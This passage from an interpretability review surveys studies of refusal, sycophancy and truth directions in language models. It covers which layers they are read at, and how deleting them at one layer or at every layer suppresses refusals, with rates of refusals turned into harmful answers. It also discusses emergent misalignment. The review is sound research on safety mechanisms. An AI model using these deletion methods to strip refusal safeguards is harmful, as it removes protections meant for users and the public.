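The remainder is also less reliable than the direction it came from. If 88 percent of a vector's squared length is shared, the remainder has about 35 percent of the vector's length but keeps much of the random error from the choice of prompts. Scaling the remainder back up to length one makes that error nearly three times as large. A remainder may therefore have no effect because it is a poor estimate.

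### Different directions from the same components

Perpendicular directions can even come from the same parts of a model. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) ranked the attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention component) in 12 models by how much their output changed when a user's claim was wrong instead of right, and again by how much it changed when a plain statement was false instead of true. Between 40 and 87 percent of the top heads were on both lists, and the two directions had cosine similarities of 0.43 to 0.81.

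Many of the same heads also ranked highly when a model agreed or disagreed with an opinion on a question with no correct answer. But the direction for opinions was almost perpendicular to the one for factual errors, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.14, so low similarity did not mean that separate components had produced the directions. Switching off the shared heads had only small and inconsistent effects on agreement with opinions, so sharing heads did not mean that the behaviours had a common cause.

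Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2 2B raised its rate of agreement with false factual claims from 28 to 81 percent, while its accuracy in judging plain statements hardly changed. Deleting the sycophancy direction from Gemma-2 27B raised the rate from 10.5 to 100 percent. The direction seems to represent that the claim is wrong, which the model needs in order to object. If it represented a tendency to agree, deleting it should have lowered the rate.

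The way Pandey built the direction may also explain why these results look more general than those of Ying and colleagues. Predictors trained on Pandey's sycophancy prompts detected false statements with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth. Ying and colleagues labelled examples by whether the model had abandoned its own answer, whereas Pandey compared prompts in which the user was wrong with prompts in which the user was right, whether or not the model agreed.

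## The layer at which a direction is measured

The same prompts can give different directions at different layers of a model, so a researcher has to choose a layer. A direction from the layer where the two sets of prompts are easiest to tell apart often has less effect on behaviour than a direction from another layer.

### How each layer changes the direction

The residual stream is a sum, so the difference between two average activations is also a sum. Let $a_k$ and $m_k$ be the outputs of the attention component and the MLP in layer $k$, and let $\Delta$ stand for the average on prompts that show the behaviour minus the average on the contrast set. At a template token, the starting lists of numbers are the same for every prompt and cancel out. The difference in means at the input to layer $l$ is then

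$$r^{(l)} = \sum_{k<l} \big(\Delta a_k + \Delta m_k\big).$$

Every layer adds two terms, which can turn the vector as well as lengthen it. Suppose the difference is $(2,0)$ after one layer and the next layer adds $(0,2)$. The result, $(2,2)$, has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the first vector. If a third layer adds $(-2,1)$, the difference becomes $(0,3)$, which is perpendicular to the first vector.

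Activations also change in length from layer to layer. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, found that activations in Qwen2.5 7B grow quickly in the early layers, level off in the middle and grow sharply again near the output. Steering with a vector of fixed length is therefore a stronger intervention at some layers than at others.

### Which components write the refusal direction

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, measured the terms of this sum in four models. A component $c$ contributes the share

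$$\alpha_c = \frac{\Delta c \cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

of the refusal direction. The largest shares came from attention components, while the MLPs made smaller contributions spread over many layers. Attention has to contribute first, because a template token differs between prompts only in what attention copies from the request. The MLPs' outputs also tended to have a similar component along the direction for harmful and harmless prompts, which mostly cancels in the difference.

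In Qwen3 4B, two MLPs had negative shares, yet leaving them out of the deletion made it less effective. This can happen because a share compares two sets of prompts, while deletion acts on each prompt separately. If an MLP's output has a component along the direction of 2 on harmful prompts and 3 on harmless ones, its share is negative, but deleting the direction from its output still lowers the component on harmful prompts by 2.

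Siu and colleagues then deleted the direction from the outputs of selected components instead of from the whole residual stream. Deleting it from 28 to 48 percent of the components before the chosen layer produced 88 to 101 percent of the full effect, although those components accounted for only 50 to 63 percent of the direction. Deleting it from all the other components had almost no effect in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4-mini. The effect was larger in Mistral Small and Qwen3 4B, where the sources of refusal seem to be more redundant.

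The paper's other main claim, that refusal lines up with particular numbers in an activation, is less convincing. The evidence is that about half of the numbers carry the effect. The researchers kept the largest entries of the direction until they had 95 percent of its squared length, which took 51 to 54 percent of the entries. A vector of random, normally distributed entries would need about 55 percent. As a control, they rotated the direction at random, but this produces an unrelated direction that would probably have failed even with all its entries.

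### Readable in one layer, effective in another

A predictor can detect a concept in a layer's activations even when later layers do not use it. Billa (2026) trained predictors that were more than 93 percent accurate at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, yet steering at the early layers had no effect (*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*). Each activation contains 2,304 numbers, so a predictor can find a difference between examples with and without the concept at almost any layer.

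Later layers can also undo a change. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model at a single layer where predictors worked well, and the effect disappeared within a few layers. Near the end of the model, a concept can remain readable after the model has finished using it.

Three studies compared the most readable layer with the most effective one. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, examined three behaviours in Llama-3.1 8B. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) studied emotion in three models that handle several kinds of input besides text, and *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) studied speech models. These are some of their results:

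| Model and property | Most readable layer | Most effective for steering | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, deception | 12 | 11–15 | Bajwa and Poesio |
| Llama-3.1 8B, high stakes | 20 | 6–10 | Bajwa and Poesio |
| Llama-3.1 8B, sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 | Bajwa and Poesio |
| MiniCPM, emotion | 10 | 19 | *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* |
| Whisper, speaker's sex or gender | 9 | 23 | *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* |
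| HuBERT, speaker's age | 13 | 12 | *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* |

The effective layers come earlier in two cases, later in two and at about the same depth in the other two. The match for deception is partly chance, because the predictors were almost perfect from layer 11 to layer 20, and Bajwa and Poesio took the earliest layer with the top score.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* proposes that steering works best at a layer that has enough information about the concept and enough layers after it to amplify the change. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. In MiniCPM, the predicted layer was off by nine, even though the researchers had fitted the thresholds separately to each model. The prediction was correct in Qwen2.5-Omni, but the fitted minimum number of later layers there was zero, so only the first condition mattered.

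### Testing every layer, or scoring them first

The most direct way to choose a layer is to test the direction from each layer on the model's behaviour, as Arditi and colleagues did. Siu and colleagues did the same for four models and chose layers 13, 14, 17 and 19, all fairly near the middle, but they deleted each direction only at the layer it came from. Their sweep shows which layer works best for extraction and deletion together, and the best layer for extraction alone could be different.

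To avoid a full sweep over layers and steering strengths, *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks layers by $d'$, a standard measure of separability. It divides the gap between the two sets' average components along the direction by the spread within each set:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/2}}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the component in each set. On multiple-choice tests of several behaviours in three models, steering at the top-ranked layer gave a median of 83 percent of the improvement at the best layer. With the top three layers, the median was 97 percent. The top-ranked layer took five test runs and the top three took 15, compared with 110 for the full sweep. The rule worked least well for hallucination.

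$d'$ differs from the accuracy of a trained predictor, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the studies in the table. $d'$ measures separation along the difference in means, the same vector used for steering, whereas a trained predictor can use any difference it finds. $d'$ also keeps rising after accuracy reaches 100 percent, so it can still rank layers that separate the prompts perfectly.

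*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses layers by a different rule. In an 80-layer model, it steers at the three layers where a predictor's accuracy rises most over the previous layer, on the grounds that the model is adding information about emotion there. The paper calls this rule a heuristic and did not optimise it.

When a researcher compares several conditions, any of these rules can favour one of them, and choosing a separate layer for each makes the cosine similarities between their directions hard to interpret. It therefore helps to report each direction's effect at its own best layer and the similarities at a shared layer.

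### Predicting where steering will work

Billa replaces the trained predictor with the model's own final step, which turns an activation into next-token probabilities. Applying this step to an earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens, shows which token would be most likely given that layer's activation. A layer's score is the share of prompts for which that token is correct, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of". The hypothesis is that steering will work at layers where the concept is already aligned with the model's output.

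Billa tested this in Gemma 2 2B on arithmetic, geography, sequences, word changes and analogies. All the scores were zero up to layer 15 of 26 and rose sharply in the later layers. With the final layer excluded, steering at the highest-scoring layer gave at least 99.6 percent of the largest effect found at any layer. Always steering at the second-to-last layer gave 79 to 100 percent, so in this model choosing the layer by its score was only modestly better than always steering late.

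The common advice to steer at the middle layer failed in two demonstrations. Billa built a vector from 20 prompts whose answer was Paris and 20 whose answer was London, then added it while the model processed the London prompts. Adding it at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Adding it at layer 13, the middle layer, did not change the text. In OLMo-2 1B, which has 16 layers, steering worked at layer 13 but had no effect at layer 8, the middle layer.

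Billa's explanation is that the middle layers of Gemma already contain the facts, but in a form that only a nonlinear predictor can read. According to the paper, such a predictor was more than 70 percent accurate at layer 15 for all five kinds of question. But in its own results, the predictor's best accuracy at any layer was 65 percent for word changes and 63 percent for analogies. For those two, the middle layer may not contain enough of the answer.

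A third demonstration concerned refusal in Llama-3.2 1B, which also has 16 layers. Billa measured how well the refusal direction separated 40 harmful prompts from 40 harmless ones at each layer, and steered at eight of the layers. Separability correlated with the effect of steering at 0.945, and Billa recommends layer 13, where separation was perfect. Steering at the four earliest of the eight layers had almost no effect, so the correlation mainly reflects a contrast between early and late layers. It supports choosing layers by separability but provides little evidence about the logit lens score, which this demonstration did not use. Separability was already 0.988 at the middle layer, so the case against steering there does not extend to refusal.

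The layers that worked in these demonstrations (layer 22 of 26 in one model, and layer 13 of 16 in two others) are all in the last fifth of the model. Arditi and colleagues excluded that part because a direction there may represent only a particular output word. Most of Billa's tests measured the probability of one word, so they could not distinguish such a direction from a more general one. The full responses from the refusal demonstration are better evidence because they show that the model stopped refusing, not just that its opening word changed.

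### Layers where the two averages have opposite signs

Dang and Ngo start by choosing one direction for the whole model. They compute the difference in means at every layer and take the vector with the highest average cosine similarity to all the others. They then intervene only at layers where the two sets' average activations have components of opposite sign along this direction $\hat{d}$:

$$\big(\mu_A^{(k)}\cdot\hat{d}\big)\big(\mu_B^{(k)}\cdot\hat{d}\big) < 0.$$

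In the early layers of Qwen2.5 7B, both averages are near zero. They lie on opposite sides of zero in the middle layers and are less separated towards the last layers. Dang and Ngo report stronger control and more coherent text than with earlier methods. But they also changed the formula for the intervention, so the choice of layers may explain only part of the improvement.

The rule depends on where zero lies relative to the two averages. Averages of 3 and −1 meet the condition, but averages of 9 and 5 do not, although both pairs are 4 apart. This dependence is useful for plain deletion, which sets the component to zero, because zero lies between the averages in the first case but far from both in the second.

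### The five layers with the largest indirect effect

Bajwa and Poesio chose a block of layers by measuring how much steering changed the model's judgement of a transcript. The model read a transcript without the behaviour and answered whether the behaviour was present, for example whether the assistant had been deceptive. If $D$ is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the normalised indirect effect is

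$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{without}}}{D_{\text{with}} - D_{\text{without}}}.$$

$D_{\text{without}}$ and $D_{\text{with}}$ are the averages for unsteered transcripts without and with the behaviour. A value of 0 means steering did not change the answer, and a value of 1 means it changed the answer as much as switching to a transcript with the behaviour would. The researchers steered one layer at a time, using that layer's own difference in means at full length. They then selected the five consecutive layers with the largest total effect, because the effect was spread over neighbouring layers.

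Steering at the selected layers changed the model's judgements more reliably than its behaviour. When Bajwa and Poesio steered towards high stakes on real conversations at twice the normal strength, the indirect effect reached 1.34, but an AI judge's rating of how seriously the model's replies treated the situation rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. In a test of sycophancy about arithmetic, the two measures moved in opposite directions. The indirect effect was −0.92, while the judge's rating of sycophancy rose from about 1 to 9.42 and the text became much less coherent.

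One reason may be that the researchers chose the block from single-layer tests but steered all five layers together. Each layer's vector is long enough on its own to move the average from one set to the other. Because the residual stream keeps what each layer adds, the combined shift could be several times larger than intended. None of the test transcripts contained the behaviour at the start, so the experiment does not show which layers are best for removing it.

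### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A direction also depends on the token at which it is measured. Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the request is harmful at the last token of the request, and by whether the model refuses at the last token of the template. They computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama-2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

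Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No".

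This is good evidence that the directions have different effects, but less clear evidence about what the refusal direction represents. In a forum discussion of the work, a reader objected that answering "No" to this question is not declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may act shallowly, by making words associated with refusal more likely. They added that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", a steered model sometimes declines to answer and sometimes says something like "No".

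The harmfulness direction also varied more between categories of harm than the refusal direction did. Two studies that took activations from different tokens could therefore disagree about whether refusal directions are specific to a category. Among the positions near the end of the request, only its last token showed the grouping by harmfulness, so moving by even one token can matter.

### Replications in small models

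Informal replications suggest that the best layer also varies between models of similar design. One covers seven chat models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Deleting a single direction removed most refusals in three Qwen and Gemma models and in Llama-3.1 8B, but had much less effect in Phi-3-mini and least in the 1B and 3B versions of Llama-3.2. The result for the 1B model is hard to reconcile with Billa's success in the same model, though the difference may be because Billa used steering rather than deletion.

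In the replication on Llama-3.1 8B, directions from about layer 15 onward were nearly identical, but the most effective ones came from layers 8 to 12. The earlier layers probably determine whether the model refuses, and the later ones carry the result forward. If so, choosing the direction that most resembles those from other layers, as Dang and Ngo do, could select one from a layer after refusal has been determined. The effect also differed by more than a factor of two between some neighbouring layers, so a rule that misses the best layer by one can lose much of the effect. The forum post *Refusal is redundantly distributed, not localized* also identifies a single most important layer in this model, by deleting the direction from one layer at a time.

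## The layers at which a direction is deleted

A researcher must choose both a direction and the layers at which to delete it, and the choice of layers affects how to interpret the result. If a model still refuses after a deletion at layer 12, the direction may be irrelevant to refusal, or later layers may have added the component back.

### Four designs

Let $\hat{r}^{(l)}$ be the direction computed from the activations at layer $l$. Experiments on deletion follow four designs:

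| Design | What the researcher deletes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | $\hat{r}^{(k)}$ at layer $k$ only | Whether the behaviour depends on this component at this depth |
| One direction everywhere | $\hat{r}^{(k)}$ at every layer | Whether the behaviour needs this direction anywhere in the model |
| Each layer's own direction | $\hat{r}^{(l)}$ at layer $l$, for every $l$ | Whether the behaviour survives when every layer loses its own direction |
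| Layers left out | One direction, or each layer's own, at some layers only | Whether deletion at the omitted layers adds anything |

Arditi and colleagues deleted one direction at every layer, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) does the same. Siu and colleagues deleted each direction only at the layer it came from. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses each layer's own direction, with a separate strength for each of 14 groups of layers.

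### How a deleted component comes back

Deletion at layer $l$ sets the component along $\hat{r}$ to zero, but the layers from $l$ onward go on adding to the residual stream. If $w^{(k)}$ is what layer $k$ adds in the edited model, the component at the input to a later layer $m$ is

$$\hat{r}\cdot x^{(m)} = \sum_{k=l}^{m-1} \hat{r}\cdot w^{(k)}.$$

Suppose the component has grown to 6 by layer 12, and the next four layers normally add 1 each, for a total of 10. A researcher deletes the component at layer 12. If what the four layers add depends on other information in the activation, they add the same amounts and the component returns to 4. If it depends on the component itself, they may add nothing, and the component stays at zero. They may also add more than usual, say 2 each, which brings the component back to 8. Researchers call this larger addition self-repair, or the hydra effect. Showing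 self-repair requires comparing what the later layers add with and without the deletion, because the component can also return when they add only their usual amounts.

If a researcher deletes the same direction at every layer, the component along it cannot return, so any behaviour that survives must depend on something else. Some of the requests for clarification that Jalal-Kamali studied survived such a deletion, so the direction was not necessary for those. But the same vector may represent something unrelated at another layer, and deleting it everywhere removes that too.

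After a direction's component is deleted at the last layer, no later layer can restore it. However, *Centered Ablation* explains that deletion there can fail or damage the text when the direction overlaps the average activation.

### One direction everywhere or each layer's own

An informal replication from July 2026 compared three of these choices in Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. It used 297 harmful prompts that the model refused and 297 everyday ones, and computed a difference in means at every layer. Deleting each direction at its own layer alone had the largest effect at layer 12. The main test used 100 other harmful prompts:

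| Deletion | Refusals suppressed | Average refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction at every layer | 97 of 100 | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction | 97 of 100 | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction, except at layer 12 | 98 of 100 | −0.96 |

Arditi and colleagues introduced the refusal score, which is the log odds that the answer opens with a refusal token. A score of −3.67 corresponds to a probability of 2.5 percent, and scores of −0.98 and −0.96 to 27 and 28 percent. The written answers hardly differ because the model always picked the most likely token, and a refusal opening with a probability of 27 percent is usually less likely than another opening. If the model had picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots commonly do, the three deletions might have produced quite different numbers of refusals.

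It may seem odd that one direction lowers the score more than 32 directions, each computed for its own layer. One possible reason is that the 32 directions describe the unedited model. Take the earlier example in which the difference in means is $(2,0)$ at one layer and $(2,2)$ at the next, where the direction is $(0.71, 0.71)$. Suppose that the layers add the same amounts after a deletion as before. The two designs then give these results:

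| Step | Second layer's direction at both layers | Each layer's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Difference at the first layer | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| After the first deletion | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| After the next layer adds (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| After the second deletion | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |

Deleting the second layer's direction at both layers removes the whole difference at the second layer. Deleting each layer's own direction leaves $(-1,1)$, because the first deletion changes the second layer's input, so the direction computed beforehand no longer matches it. Belrose and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting each layer's edit after the earlier ones. The replication did not test this explanation, and layer 12 may simply provide a better direction than most other layers.

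### What leaving out one layer shows

In this model, deletion at layer 12 is unnecessary when the researcher deletes at the other 31 layers. The replication concludes that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary, but leaving out one layer is a weak test of redundancy. The component that survives at layer 12 stays in the residual stream only until the next layer, where the researcher deletes a direction that is probably very similar. Finding out whether the layers around layer 12 are necessary would require leaving out several neighbouring layers, or deleting only before or only after them.

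The replication also describes layer 12's direction as unusually transferable because it works when deleted at all 32 layers, but it did not test any other layer's direction this way. It also did not use a random direction as a control, so it is unclear how much of the change in the scores comes from disturbing every layer.

There is evidence that models differ in how redundant refusal is, so a result from one model cannot show that it is redundant in language models generally. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a narrower edit, which removes the direction only from what a single layer adds and leaves in place what earlier layers added. The refusal rate on new harmful prompts fell from 57.5 percent to zero in an OLMo model and from 100 percent to zero in a Qwen model, but only from 90 to 47.5 percent in a Llama model. Llama may have more sources of refusal. It also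 had more layers after the edit that could restore the component. The edit was at layer 13 of 32, which left 18 layers after it, compared with 12 or 13 in the other two models.

### Refusals that the keyword list miscounted

The replication counted refusals by searching each response for words on a list. On the harmful prompts, the apparent refusals that remained after deletion were answers that contained a listed word, such as one saying that the importance of something "cannot be overstated". After these were recounted as answers, deleting layer 12's direction at every layer and deleting each layer's own direction both suppressed all 100 refusals, so only the score for the first token, not the written answers, could show a difference between the two methods.

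Matching replies against the list produced more errors on harmless prompts. Before any intervention, it counted 15 of 100 replies to everyday requests as refusals, but a check by hand found none. One prompt asked the model to categorise a news article but did not include the article. The model replied that it couldn't help and asked for the text, and this was counted as a refusal because it contained the word "can't". That reply would be a refusal under the broader definition of Joad and colleagues.

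The first-token score can also be wrong. After steering towards refusal, the model still wrote the first line of a story, which began "As he rummaged through the dusty attic". The opening had a refusal score of 8.04, presumably because "As" also begins the stock phrase "As an AI".

### Deleting at one layer in audio models

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested deletion at one layer more carefully. These models combine a speech-processing component with a text model that has already learned to refuse. Foo and Lee wanted to know whether refusal of a spoken request depends on the speech component or the text model.

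They converted 588 harmful prompts in 14 categories to speech and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same subject. For each layer, they computed a direction from some of the categories, deleted it at that layer alone and tested the deletion on categories they had held back. They also rescaled each activation to its original length, so the edit changed only its direction. Their measure, the refusal margin, compares the model's scores for tokens that open refusals with its scores for tokens that open answers, and is positive when the model leans towards refusing.

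In Qwen2.5-Omni, which has 28 text layers, the margin on harmful prompts was 6.85 before deletion. It changed by these amounts:

| Layer of deletion | Four unseen categories | One unseen category at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| 14 | −2.51 | −3.29 |
| 16 | −7.10 | −7.53 |
| 17 | −9.19 | not tested |
| 20 | −5.43 | −4.96 |

Deleting random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02. Switching off the speech encoder changed it by −4.7, so the model was using the audio. Deleting a direction at the point where the speech component passes its output to the text model changed the margin by only −0.013, so the model's refusals did not depend on the tested direction at that point. The other four models also depended most on directions in the text model.

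The component along the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly at every text layer tested. This included layer 8, where deleting the direction had about one seventieth of the effect it had at layer 16. As in other cases, the concept could be read at layers well before those where deleting it had much effect.

To check which tokens mattered, Foo and Lee recorded each prompt's component along the direction at the last token before the answer, deleted the direction at every token, and then added that one value back to all of them. This restored 95 percent of the margin. Only the last token gets back roughly its original value, so most of the effect must come from that token.

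### A control direction from harmless prompts

A random direction is a weak control, so Foo and Lee also built directions by splitting harmless prompts into two groups and subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. These directions are derived in the same way as the refusal direction, but from groups that don't differ in harmfulness. Across eight such splits, deleting the direction changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most. This result was ambiguous under the rule Foo and Lee had set in advance for interpreting the test.

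The harmless prompts came from templates, while the harmful ones were naturally worded commands, so the original direction also represented a difference in style. When Foo and Lee recomputed it with naturally worded harmless prompts from XSTest, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. That is nearly four times the average effect of the harmless controls but slightly smaller than the largest control effect. The layers still differed, as the effect at layer 8 was only −0.03. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which layers the margin is sensitive at than of how much of the effect comes from harm. For this reason, Foo and Lee call the direction "refusal-linked" and do not claim that it represents harmfulness alone.

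Similar changes in the margin also had very different effects on what the models wrote:

| Model | Margin before deletion | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

In the first two models the change was larger than the original margin, so the average fell below zero. In the other two it would have stayed positive. This explanation can only be rough, because the original margins and the changes come from separate runs. It would also explain why three very different scores in the replication came with the same written behaviour, since all three were below zero and how far below made little difference to which token was most likely.

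### Do later layers compensate?

Foo and Lee also deleted the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, using each layer's own direction. The margin changed by −6.01, which is 85 percent of the effect of deletion at layer 16 alone in the same run. Deletion at layer 8 alone has almost no effect, so later layers may normally repair the loss but be unable to when their own directions are deleted too. But the group includes layer 15, where deletion has a large effect on its own. Deleting the directions at layers 8 to 13 would be a better test because it excludes the layers already known to matter.

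Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found more direct evidence of compensation. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B into features. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they searched for a set of features whose deletion would stop the model from refusing. They found such a set for about 70 percent of the prompts in Llama and 33 percent in Gemma.

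Many of the features in these sets were inactive on the prompts tested, including 77 of 110 in Llama. Although deleting an inactive feature should make no difference, leaving these features out of the deletion reduced the number of prompts for which it worked from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. The researchers concluded that deleting the active features must have switched on some of the inactive ones, which then helped to restore the refusal.

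To check this, they deleted only the active features and recorded what happened to the dormant ones. In Llama, 74 percent of the dormant features became active on the special tokens that software adds around a request, and about 97 percent of those did so on the marker that opens the text. The marker comes before the request and the model attends only to earlier tokens, so its activations at the marker are the same whatever the user asks. The features that became active there were therefore reacting to the deletion and could not reflect the content of the request.

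These features could still affect refusal, because every later token can draw on the opening marker. When Prakash and colleagues strengthened them on the marker in Gemma and asked about the benefits of meditation, the model called meditation harmful or refused to answer. Llama repeated the word "no", which is weaker evidence of a link with refusal.

As a control, the researchers deleted equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. This stopped no refusals in Llama and five in Gemma, so the features they selected matter. The control does not establish that the compensation is specific to refusal, which would require knowing whether random deletions also switch on dormant features. The choice of autoencoder could also matter, since Prakash and colleagues cite evidence that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points share only about 30 percent of their features.

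### Erasing negation and sentiment in BERT

The effect of depth is not peculiar to refusal. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, used LEACE to erase three concepts at each of the 12 layers of BERT-base. The concepts were negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). Billa measured how much closer together the activations of paired sentences moved after the erasure. The sentences in each pair differ mainly in the concept, as "the film was good" and "the film was not good" do. The distances shrank by these percentages:

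| Concept | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 3.2 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Sentiment | 2.6 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Entailment | 0.1 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 3.1 |

Random erasures of the same size changed the distances by less than 1 percent. All three concepts account for more of the distance in the later layers, but only negation has its highest value at layer 11. Erasing all three at the same layer would therefore favour some concepts over others.

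These distances describe activations and don't always match effects on behaviour, though Billa treats them as a sign of behavioural relevance. Erasing negation at layer 6 lowered BERT's accuracy on an inference test from 59 to 45.7 percent, but erasing it at deeper layers, where the distances shrank more, slightly improved average performance on the same test. Of 11 checks that each erasure mainly affected its own concept, three failed, one of them because the task was too easy to show any loss. Billa presents the analysis only as supporting evidence for a study of how training changes different layers.

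### Varying the condition and the layer together

If the best layer differs between concepts, it may also differ between kinds of refusal, languages or subjects. Few experiments vary both the condition and the layer, and most of these measure directions without deleting them.

The closest study is *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), which trained linear predictors of truth at every layer of four models, using statements about city locations and arithmetic. In Llama-3.1 8B, predictors for simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4, while those for arithmetic became accurate only in much later layers. Predictors for statements about how many of five cities are in a given country also became accurate later, so the difference depends on the steps a task requires as well as on its subject.

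Whether a direction transferred between conditions also depended on the layer. From layer 4 to layer 10, a predictor trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards, with false ones above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of predictor worked on both affirmative and negated statements. Researchers who tested only layer 7 would therefore have concluded that the two kinds of statement have opposite truth directions, and would have missed the direction they share in the middle layers.

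The results of Poulis and colleagues do not show what deletion would do. Deleting a direction has the same effect as deleting its opposite, so deleting a direction that ranks negated statements backwards might still remove the information about truth from both negated and affirmative statements. The model's answers also might not depend on that information at layer 7.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They deleted directions, but compared conditions, which were the sets of training examples, across layers only by the similarity of their directions. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the choice of layer hardly affected this similarity. The directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had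 cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.82 across the layers, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code had similarities of −0.10 to 0.02.

Li and colleagues deleted directions only at layer 32. Deleting the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 percent, while deleting the nearly perpendicular direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 percent. They take this as evidence against a single direction for misalignment. A comparison with random directions would show whether the increase is specific to the insecure-code direction, and results from other layers would show whether it occurs only at layer 32.

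Studies of refusal have varied the condition and the layer separately. Maskey and colleagues computed global and task-specific directions at each layer. A linear predictor could identify the task from the early layers, but the difference between falsely refused and answered requests became clear only through the middle layers. Their behavioural test did not compare layers. Foo and Lee treated speech and text as two conditions. Deleting the text direction from the audio model had 99 percent of the effect of deleting the audio direction, and deleting the audio direction had 73 percent of the text direction's effect on text. They tested this transfer only at layer 16. Joad and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal but used one setting for all the directions in each model.

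No published experiment appears to have deleted both general and condition-specific directions at each layer in turn and tested every deletion on every condition. False refusals would be a suitable case. A researcher could compute three directions at each layer of a 32-layer model, one from programming questions, one from household questions and a pooled one from a balanced sample of both. Deleting each direction only at the layer where it was computed, and then at every layer, would give 192 deletions to test on new questions of both kinds. If the programming direction worked on programming questions at some layers and the pooled direction worked on them at none, that would show that the condition matters. If the two worked equally well, each at its own best layer, that would suggest that the choice of layer matters more than the condition.

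## Sets of directions and directions chosen for each prompt

Some researchers search for a region of directions that all control a behaviour, and others compute a new direction for each prompt, instead of using one global direction or a fixed list of condition-specific ones. Conditional steering uses one direction, but only on prompts that meet a condition.

### Finding a direction by its effects

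Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal directions by gradient descent instead of taking a difference in means. They started from a random direction and adjusted it towards three aims: deleting the direction should stop refusals, adding it should induce them, and deleting it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. These aims resemble the tests that Arditi and colleagues applied to candidate directions they had already computed.

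The third aim reduced side effects. On TruthfulQA, where deletion had lowered the scores of every model that Arditi and colleagues tested, the results were:

| Model | Unmodified | Difference in means deleted | Optimised direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
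| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The optimised direction avoided an average of 40 percent of the loss. Some of the damage from deleting a difference in means therefore probably comes from other features mixed into it, and could be avoided while still weakening refusal. The optimised direction usually did better on other benchmarks too. Llama-3 8B's MMLU score, for example, fell from 58.1 to 55.5 when the researchers deleted the difference in means, but was 58.2 when they deleted the optimised direction.

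However, the optimised directions depend on the difference in means. The researchers generated the target responses for the search by deleting or adding the difference-in-means direction, so they were searching for directions that reproduce its effects with less damage.

### Refusal cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for several directions at once. Given $n$ perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_n$ of length one, a cone is the set of all their combinations with no negative multiples:

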